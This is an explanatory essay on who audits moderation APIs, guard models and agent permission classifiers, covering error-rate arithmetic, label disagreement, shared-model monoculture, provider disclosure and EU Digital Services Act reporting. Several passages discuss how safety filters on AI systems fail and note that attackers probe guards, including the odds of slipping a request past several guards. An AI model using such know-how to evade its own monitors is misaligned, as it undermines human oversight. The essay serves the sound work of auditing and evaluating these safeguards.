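# Who Audits the Gatekeeper Models That Make Allow and Deny Decisions

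## What gatekeeper models are and who could audit them

A gatekeeper model is a machine-learning model that decides whether to allow, block or reroute content or actions. It may check posts on a website, requests to a chatbot, the chatbot's answers, or actions that an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) is about to take. Many companies rent or download such a model instead of building one, so the same model can be used in thousands of products and make the same mistakes in all of them. Auditing it means finding out how often its decisions are wrong and whom the errors affect. How much an audit can find out depends a good deal on who has access to the model.

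In June 2026 a developer was testing a system that quotes prices for industrial safety equipment. It ran on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models. A user asked for a gas detection tube, an ordinary instrument for measuring low concentrations of gas in a workplace, and got no answer. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, lists what came back instead.

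Azure's filter processes a request before the language model does. It grades the text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high severity. The filter graded the detection tube safe in every category except one concerned with physical harm, which it graded medium. Whoever configures the filter chooses the severity level at which it starts blocking. Here that level must have been medium or lower, because the result was "filtered: true". The service returned an error code, and the request never reached the language model. The buyer saw whatever the quotation system's programmers had written for that error. dw-eastwind suspected that the product name contained a chemical term, which the filter had matched without regard to the industrial setting. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed from the response, which gave a category and a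 level but no reason.

A month earlier, Rota (2026) had reported a similar failure in a voice bot that answers patients' questions about vaccination (*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*). The filter allowed "Are vaccines safe?" but blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" None of the four categories is about medical misinformation, and the two forum moderators who replied could only guess at the cause. Customers post their worst cases on forums like this one, so the posts show that such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

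### Three families

Azure's filter is a moderation API, an online service that returns scores or labels for content a business sends it. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint is perhaps the plainest example. It scores text and images from 0 to 1 in each of 13 fixed categories, where a higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. In the worked example in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only the first category. Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity and will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Amazon also sells a filter of this kind as part of its Bedrock service.

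A guard model screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. Most of the well-known ones are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. These include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They are themselves language models retrained to classify, and some are small. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

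Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the hazard categories that the text falls under. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the first token (roughly, the first word) serves as the score for "unsafe", and that a deployer can apply a threshold to this score. ShieldGemma works in much the same way with "Yes" and "No". WildGuard gives three verdicts in one pass, on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* lists dozens of such tools, both hosted and downloadable.

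Permission classifiers, the newest family, check what an AI agent is about to do, whereas the other two families check what somebody is about to read. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the agent as a policy that selects actions, such as a database write, each of which changes the state of the outside world. If the classifier misses a harmful action, the agent can delete files. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a classifier the default for new sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

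### Fixed categories and written policies

Most moderation APIs and some guard models use harm categories that the provider fixes in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how such a classifier is trained. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to be retrained if the policy changes.

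With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the policy along with each item. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating. The model applies the rule to the post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In the version Mozilla.ai documents under *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, the standing instruction a language model gets before a conversation starts, and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. Models that take a supplied policy and models with a built-in one are both in current use. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested its own model against two of the first kind, gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, and one of the second, Qwen3Guard.

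The flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every item is slow. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the items they flag to a reasoning model, so a decision can depend on two models.

If a model with fixed categories wrongly grades a detection tube as dangerous, an auditor can attribute the error to whoever trained it. With a guard that reads a policy, the same error may come from the model or from a badly written rule. Testing that guard under one deployer's rule also gives only weak evidence of how it will perform under another's.

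### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper model's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Its miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it allows. The counts below come from an invented example in which one model gives each of 200 harmful and 800 harmless requests a score from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Harmful: blocked | Harmful: allowed | Harmless: blocked | Harmless: allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
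|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 | 20/200 = 10% | 40/800 = 5% |
| 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 8 | 792 | 50/200 = 25% | 8/800 = 1% |

The model is the same in both rows. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 means it blocks 32 fewer harmless requests but lets 30 more harmful ones through. Only a better model can lower both error rates, so we learn very little when a provider or deployer reports just one of them.

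Specialist language produces both kinds of error. The detection tube looks like a false positive caused by a chemical name. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a finance example, a request for ways to hide "haircuts", which are risk-based reductions in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. A general-purpose guard may well pass this request, a false negative, because nothing in the wording looks harmful if the model doesn't recognize the financial sense of the term.

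Both rates also depend on which items are counted as harmful, and people disagree about that. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose classification could reasonably vary with context or policy. It counts such content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, which amounts to a choice between two thresholds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also found that public test sets, and the guard models themselves, follow inconsistent policies, so the same verdict can count as a miss on one test set and as correct on another.

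### Who controls what

The provider trains the model and, unless the model takes a written policy, defines the categories. The deployer, the business that builds the model into a product, usually picks the threshold and decides what happens when a score passes it. These choices can greatly affect how posts are handled. Discourse, which makes forum software, says its plug-in lets a forum warn a writer when Perspective's toxicity score passes 0.85, for example, and flag the post to moderators when it passes 0.9. At the default thresholds, the standard Perspective model flags an affectionate message with a swear word in it, but an alternative model that Jigsaw trained to recognise only severe toxicity does not.

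Amazon's customers can block content and show a preset message instead, or only record what the filter detected, as AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. OpenAI leaves the decision entirely to the deployer and advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy. Microsoft keeps more control and lets only approved customers turn off a harm category. Deployers can also configure permission classifiers. In Claude Code, an organisation can list the code repositories and web domains it trusts so that the classifier stops blocking routine work there.

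The settings are easy to get wrong. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to High blocks everything that the model classifies as harmful with low, medium or high confidence, so High is Amazon's strictest setting. Microsoft's levels measure severity instead, and the setting is the lowest severity that the filter flags, so High stops only the worst content. Yet Microsoft labels High "most restrictive" and Low "least restrictive", which is backwards, judging by the behaviour that the same table describes. Microsoft also advises deployers to start restrictive by beginning with "higher severity thresholds", but a business that followed this advice literally would start with the filter that blocks least.

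Deployers also have to do some of the testing. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter in eight languages, and it warns that error rates may vary in others and that customers should do their own tests there. There are also complaints about the filter in those eight languages. For example, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) reports that the filter blocked a French sentence about whether to address a user formally or informally, classifying it as sexual content of medium severity.

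The buyer of the detection tube is in the weakest position to audit the decision. The model returns the category, severity and filtered flag to the deployer's software, and users see them only if the deployer chooses to pass them on. Users usually don't know which model blocked the request or what the threshold was, and may not know that a model was involved.

### What counts as an audit

Providers publish scores for their models. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one for each category of its moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how well the model separates harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds. It is useful for comparing models, but a shop can't use it to work out how many customers it will turn away at its chosen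 threshold.

A score like this is a benchmark result, a single number for one model on one fixed set of examples. An audit starts from a question about a particular system in use, and how much the answer is worth depends on who asked. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines an audit by its target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (what they may see), the standards of conduct that bind them, and when the audit happens and what follows from it. An audit may use a benchmark as one of its tools.

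Audits come in three types. In a first-party audit, the provider tests its own model. In a second-party audit, someone hired by the provider tests it, and in a third-party audit, someone independent of the provider does. Not everyone draws these lines in the same place. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) also count a customer who checks a supplier's product as a second party, which would include a deployer that tests a filter on its own traffic. They note that some people call a paid consultant a third party, while others say such an audit isn't external because of who pays for it. For example, Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and described the firm as a third party. Under the definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, the firm was a second party because it had a contract with the developer.

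Raji and colleagues add that work by academics, journalists and non-profit groups does not conventionally count as auditing, no matter how much it has exposed. That convention seems too narrow for gatekeeper models, because it would exclude a researcher who is independent of the provider, buys access to a moderation API and tests it without asking permission.

That researcher lacks access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes limited access as typical for auditors, and third parties who do not notify the company as having the least. In the detection tube case, an auditor with black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see verdicts, could submit the names of a few hundred industrial instruments and count how many the filter blocks. With the weights, the auditor could run the same test at any scale and at every threshold, on a copy that nobody could alter during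 the test. With the training data, the auditor could check whether the chemical term appeared only in examples that people had labelled harmful. The auditor would need the internal logs to learn how many real buyers the filter had turned away. For a hosted filter such as Azure's, outsiders normally have only black-box access.

Evaluating any gatekeeper model requires evidence of how much its provider and deployers keep hidden, and whether outsiders can work around that. It also requires checking whether the errors fall more heavily on some people than on others, such as those who write in French or in dialect. The model should be tested under attack too, because its average error rate is a poor guide to how it handles somebody trying to get past the filter. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and that policies built on the scores may need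 recalibration, so a finding from one year may not hold in the next. It is also unclear whether providers should release their guards' weights to everyone, since the weights that let an auditor test a guard properly also let an attacker rehearse against it.

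## What an error rate can and cannot prove

An auditor counts a gatekeeper model's wrong verdicts on test items, then needs some arithmetic to turn that count into a claim about the model in daily use. The most common mistake is to forget how rare harmful content usually is.

### When almost everything is harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. So only 900 of its 10,890 blocks, about 8%, are correct.

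The share of blocks that are right is the guard's precision. Write π for the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate:

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

When π is tiny, precision depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the miss rate m. In this example, eliminating misses would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same 47.4% for a hypothetical deception defence with these rates.

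Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what a block does. Eleven false alarms for every hit may be reasonable if a block only sends the request to a human reviewer, but that ratio is harder to defend if the user gets no answer. Even with precision this low, the guard lets through 99 out of 100 harmless requests.

On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the same guard would have a precision of 98.9%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how poorly such a figure can predict precision on data where the target is rarer. It compares one detector's results on three collections of data, in which its target made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the items. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on the first two collections but was only 18.3% on the third, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above.

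Guard models have the same problem. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested their own Polish-language guard and a rival, HerBERT-PL-Guard, on 3,000 real user prompts, and reported precision of 77.65% for theirs and 31.55% for the rival. Those percentages work out to 66 correct alerts out of 85, against 65 out of 206. The two models therefore caught almost the same number of harmful prompts and differed almost entirely in false alarms. The smallest Qwen3Guard model reached only 11.4% precision on the same prompts. *Baszta* (2026), which presents another Polish classifier, explains that broad detectors like this one can still score well on test sets rich in harmful items. One of the sets it uses is 43.7% harmful, and another is entirely harmful.

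Models with similar summary scores can perform very differently once false alarms are limited. Guard papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items caught. *Iris Content Guard* reports F1 scores on requests of 88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model. When the testers set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris still caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, but DeepSeek caught only 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold discards many correct flags. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high for a filter that blocks outright, because it would mean 49,950 wrong blocks among the million requests above.

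Few auditors know the base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates. It also warns that a guard may do worse on deliberately difficult harmless items than on ordinary ones. A false positive rate measured on the difficult items is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in everyday use.

### How many items a comparison needs

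Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 4% of those in a dialect. An auditor who tests 100 harmless posts from each group should expect about two blocks in standard English and four in the dialect. But about a quarter of the time, the dialect sample would have no more blocks than the standard English one, and the auditor would see no sign of a problem.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many items are enough. By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). With groups of equal size and false positive rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs

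n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen level and power. For 2% and 4%, this comes to about 1,140 harmless posts per group. The auditor should then expect some 23 blocks in one group and 46 in the other, a gap that chance seldom produces. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small gaps are expensive to detect. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,820 posts per group.

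To compare miss rates, an auditor needs harmful requests, which are scarce. About 200 per group are enough to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%. But if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor sampling ordinary traffic would have to read about 200,000 requests per group to find them. This is a good reason to build test sets with a lot of harmful content, even though precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

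If an audit is too small, finding no significant difference shows almost nothing. Singh and colleagues set up their test so the auditor must prove unfairness, which suits an outsider who wants to be sure before making an accusation. They suggest that a provider checking its own model might reverse the hypotheses, so it must prove fairness. Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the filter treats every group alike.

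### What a clean record proves

Some tests find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

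If an auditor sends 200 harmless requests and the guard allows them all, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 1.5%. The guard might still have the 1% rate that produced 9,990 wrong blocks in a million requests. A guard with that rate would allow all 200 requests about 13% of the time.

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the bound on the failure rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. Many test sets are too small for the stricter limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of 313 prompts. The largest suite the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and even a run with no failures would leave a bound of 0.14%.

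All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose 300 error-free tests consist of 10 scenarios in 30 wordings each. If the guard's verdict depends only on the scenario, the auditor has in effect run 10 tests, and the bound on the error rate is 26% instead of 1%. If the wording matters somewhat, the bound is between these two figures. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of wordings per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With r at 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 19 independent ones.

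*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same warning about invoices that share one supplier's template. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports on their own models and found one count of repeated attempts at a single task, and another of tasks that the model could try 30 times. Neither kind of count can be used as n. A reported 0% with no denominator is even weaker evidence, because it may have been rounded.

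A bound on the guard's error rate calculated from randomly chosen requests assumes that future requests will be drawn the same way. Attackers look for the inputs on which the guard fails, so the bound doesn't limit how often they succeed.

### Disputed labels and arbitrary verdicts

So far we have assumed that every test item is labelled correctly. If a flawless filter is tested on 1,000 posts labelled harmless, 20 of which actually break the rules, it will block those 20 and the auditor will record a false positive rate of 2%. If the labellers made 40 such mistakes in 1,000 posts in dialect, the auditor would record a rate of 4% for dialect. These results would be identical to those of the unfair filter in the earlier illustration, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in them.

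Errors of this size are quite possible. *Iris Content Guard* reports that two language models checked the labels in ten public test sets against the paper's own policy, and both rejected about 16% of them. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used collection. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the researchers had picked borderline prompts that were hard for a classifier, so both figures would probably be higher for the whole collection.

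Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some of it varies with the labellers' demographic group. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. For the same comments, the estimated probability of wanting removal was 0.33 for women, 0.30 for men and 0.39 for Asian respondents. They also simulated moderation by teams of different composition. As the share of men on a team rose from 10% to 90%, the share of toxicity, as women rated it, that moderation removed fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users got the least protection even from a team that mirrored the US population. The simulation used people's verdicts directly, without training a classifier on them, so it can't show how much of the effect a trained model would inherit. But the results suggest that a "harmless" label in an audit partly reflects what is harmless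 to the people who did the labelling.

One response is to keep raters' disagreement in the data. Wróbel and colleagues collected seven or eight ratings per text and trained their guard on the percentage of raters who put a text in each category. To evaluate it, they still needed yes-or-no labels, so they set a threshold of 60% agreement, and a different threshold would have given different error rates.

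Better labels wouldn't remove all the arbitrariness, because some of it comes from training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) took the most accurate of eight popular toxicity detectors and trained its base model 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then dropped five less accurate versions, leaving 35 with roughly equal accuracy. On about 34% of posts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts.

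Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. That overstates the problem, because a post counts if even one of the 35 versions disagrees, so the figure can only grow as researchers train more versions. Their other measure better shows what would have changed if the provider had shipped a different version. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts, or about 1 in 12, which is still a lot for an arbitrary choice. Ordinary posts would probably produce less disagreement, because the researchers used test sets designed to be difficult. On three of them, the original detector was right only 58% to 68% of the time.

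Two findings are harder to explain away. The versions sometimes conflicted on posts where all the human annotators had agreed. They also conflicted at different rates depending on the target, on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. An outsider with black-box access couldn't detect any of this, because it shows up only when someone compares several trained versions.

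Later work finds similar instability in models that read a written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested four language models that judge whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe. They reworded the policy, had three annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and compared the verdicts with those from rerunning the original. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive change for three of the four models. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were in clear cases, depending on the model. A larger model showed no extra changes under equivalent rewrites, so the problem may shrink as judges improve, although 31% of the verdicts it did change were still in clear cases. These models were grading agents for benchmarks rather than guarding a product, but a deployer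 who writes a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has good reason to test several wordings.

### One model in many products

Suppose a million people each send one harmless request to each of ten services, and each service has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking any person. The services either run ten fully independent models or share one model and one threshold.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
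|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People blocked at least once | about 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People blocked by all ten | almost certainly none | 50,000 |

If ten independent models each wrongly block 5% of people, the chance that all ten block the same person is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Sharing one model doesn't change the number of errors, but it concentrates them on fewer people, who are then left with no alternative.

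In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), which is mainly about hiring and lending, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that this concentration is the real wrong. They call a decision arbitrary if it fails to serve the decider's own aims, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. A single employer who does this is foolish, they argue, but generally doesn't wrong the people it rejects, who have no general right to a rational decision. If every employer uses the same tool, though, the same people lose a whole field of opportunity. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary tool can't provide and even an accurate one may not. Creel and Hellman add that a model can meet the usual standards of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals every time, so the group comparisons described above could miss the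 problem.

Their argument depends on how much a person loses, and they accept that it is weaker in less important areas of life. Failing to get a quote for a gas detection tube is clearly a smaller loss than being unable to find work. Someone whose way of writing sets off the same filter on every large platform has a much stronger complaint.

Other researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that decision-makers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. They mainly apply this result to employers choosing among applicants. It may not apply to moderation services, because they don't compete for a limited supply of posts.

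In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) study outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Different brands of guard may therefore be less independent than they look, and most real cases probably fall between the two columns of the table.

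Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the worry about exclusion is mistaken, at least for hiring. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. If one firm turns you down, the next may still hire you, because the candidates ranked above you have already taken other jobs. They concede that this changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they dismiss that case because it would mean that using more algorithms creates more jobs. Gatekeeper models, however, normally do work by threshold. A filter has no quota of posts to allow, and it blocks every post that scores above the threshold. Their main reply therefore fails for these models, and the argument about exclusion is stronger for moderation than for the hiring decisions that inspired it.

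Creel and Hellman's remedy is to make the decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, but variety also helps attackers. If ten independent guards each miss 10% of harmful requests, someone who tries the same request on all ten has a 65% chance that at least one allows it. With one shared guard, the chance stays at 10%.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, and this part of their reply applies to gatekeeper models. An auditor looking for the gap between 2% and 4% needs about 2,280 harmless posts to test one shared model, and ten times as many verdicts to test ten separate ones. If the provider then corrects the shared model, every product that uses the new version benefits. In practice the advantage is smaller, because deployers who set different thresholds get different false positive rates from the same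 model. An auditor who can only send posts to one finished product learns only that product's rate, and would need the model's raw scores to work out the others.

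## What providers disclose and what the law requires of them

An auditor who can't get a model's raw scores has to start from what its provider has published, and providers of moderation APIs may not even disclose which model is running. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services and noted what their developers disclosed. The services were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend.

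| Detail | Developers that disclosed it | Developers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the interface | 5 | 0 |
| Date of the model | 2 | 3 |
| Version of the model | 1 | 4 |
| Type of model | 1 | 4 |

The interface version is the least useful of these because it identifies the format of requests and replies, and a company can swap the model behind it without changing the version number. The developers left out 11 of 15 details about the models themselves. A researcher who got a different error rate from one of these services a year later would usually have no document showing whether the provider had changed the model.

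Some services also failed to define their harm categories clearly. To score these services against test sets labelled for hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues had to judge which of each service's categories best matched the labels, then use the highest of the matching scores. The measured error rates therefore depend partly on how the researchers interpreted the categories, and a provider can object that they misread them.

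### What current documentation leaves out

OpenAI's current moderation model has a date in its name, so an auditor can tell which version produced a result. Error rates are harder to find. OpenAI's published scores don't include a false positive rate, and Microsoft leaves testing in all but eight languages to its customers. Meta's model card (the information sheet released with a model) for Llama Guard 3 gives a false positive rate for each of eight languages, but Meta measured these on its own test set.

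Figures by social group are rarer still. Jigsaw has published model cards that score Perspective separately on comments mentioning particular identity groups. A business that uses a service without such figures has to measure the gaps itself, which can take more than a thousand posts per group. Few small deployers seem likely to do this.

Providers tend to describe their training data without releasing it. The Allen Institute, however, published WildGuardMix, the dataset it used to train WildGuard. Anyone can search those examples for skewed labels, but only Microsoft can check the training data for the filter that blocked the gas detection tube.

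Providers also give little advice on setting thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that they give more, because the services' scores often separated hateful from harmless text better than their yes-or-no verdicts did. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the wording of the deployer's policy largely determines how strict the model is, as a threshold would. That policy is therefore the most important document for an audit, but the deployer may never publish it.

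Downloaded weights don't change, so an auditor and a deployer can compare files to confirm that they are running the same model, provided the deployer is willing to say which model it uses.

Providers write their documentation for developers, and the deployer decides whether a blocked user can appeal. Even the developers who reported the detection tube and the vaccination bot did so on a public support forum.

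### What Europe requires of platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most detailed law on these matters. It regulates intermediary services, including web hosts, forums and social networks, and their duties increase with their size and role. "Very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. Even the smallest services have some. For example, Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires them to give users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

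Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires services that moderate content to report on their use of automated means, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Small companies are exempt. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" is a colloquial term with no settled meaning, which leaves room for deficient reporting. For example, if only 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate.

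The European Commission later issued reporting templates, in force since July 2025, that call for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of harmful items caught, or one minus the miss rate). Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break their indicators down by official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format, from eight social networks for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

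The overall figures look excellent at first, but they are hard to interpret. If a platform calculated all three on the same items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and π for that share. Misses make up π(1 − R) of all items and wrongful flags make up πR(1 − P)/P. Together they must equal 1 − A, so

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

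The first three columns of figures below come from Trujillo and colleagues, and the last follows from the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
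| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100%, which is impossible |

Rounding makes some of these estimates rough, but it can't explain differences this large. TikTok's figures make sense only if nearly everything it counted broke the rules, whereas Facebook's make sense only if almost nothing did. TikTok might have counted only videos that a person or system had already picked out. The two companies appear to have measured different things and entered them in the same field on the form. Facebook and Pinterest both report 96% precision, yet their figures imply that Facebook wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 3,000 of the harmless items it counted and Pinterest roughly 1 in 10. Snapchat's three figures can't all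 describe the same set of items, at least under the standard definitions.

YouTube's report is the oddest. A recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percent. It is more likely that YouTube counts in an unusual way than that its classifiers are that bad, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell. Outsiders can't yet use the numbers the law requires to compare classifiers or to check one.

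**Article 17** requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons and, where applicable, disclose its use of automated means. Platforms must also send each statement to a public database. The eight networks submitted 630 million statements in six months. The statements contain only metadata about each action, so a researcher can't look up the post and decide whether the filter was right.

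The statements don't reliably show whether a filter was involved, either. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its statements as non-automated even though it had acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statement as fully automated. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held about 170,000. The database is therefore a poor guide for auditors trying to find automated decisions.

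Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about a decision free of charge for at least six months. Platforms can't leave their answers to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise them. This rule doesn't cover the original decision, which a classifier may make without any human involvement.

Users have exercised this right heavily. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million decisions in the law's first two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, admitting nearly 50 million mistakes. The 30% is not a false positive rate, because people presumably complain more often when they think they have a case, and the total includes human decisions as well as automated ones. Users can turn next to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's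 decision in 52% of the cases they closed, among more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. That figure is even more affected by self-selection, because these users chose both to complain and to take the dispute further.

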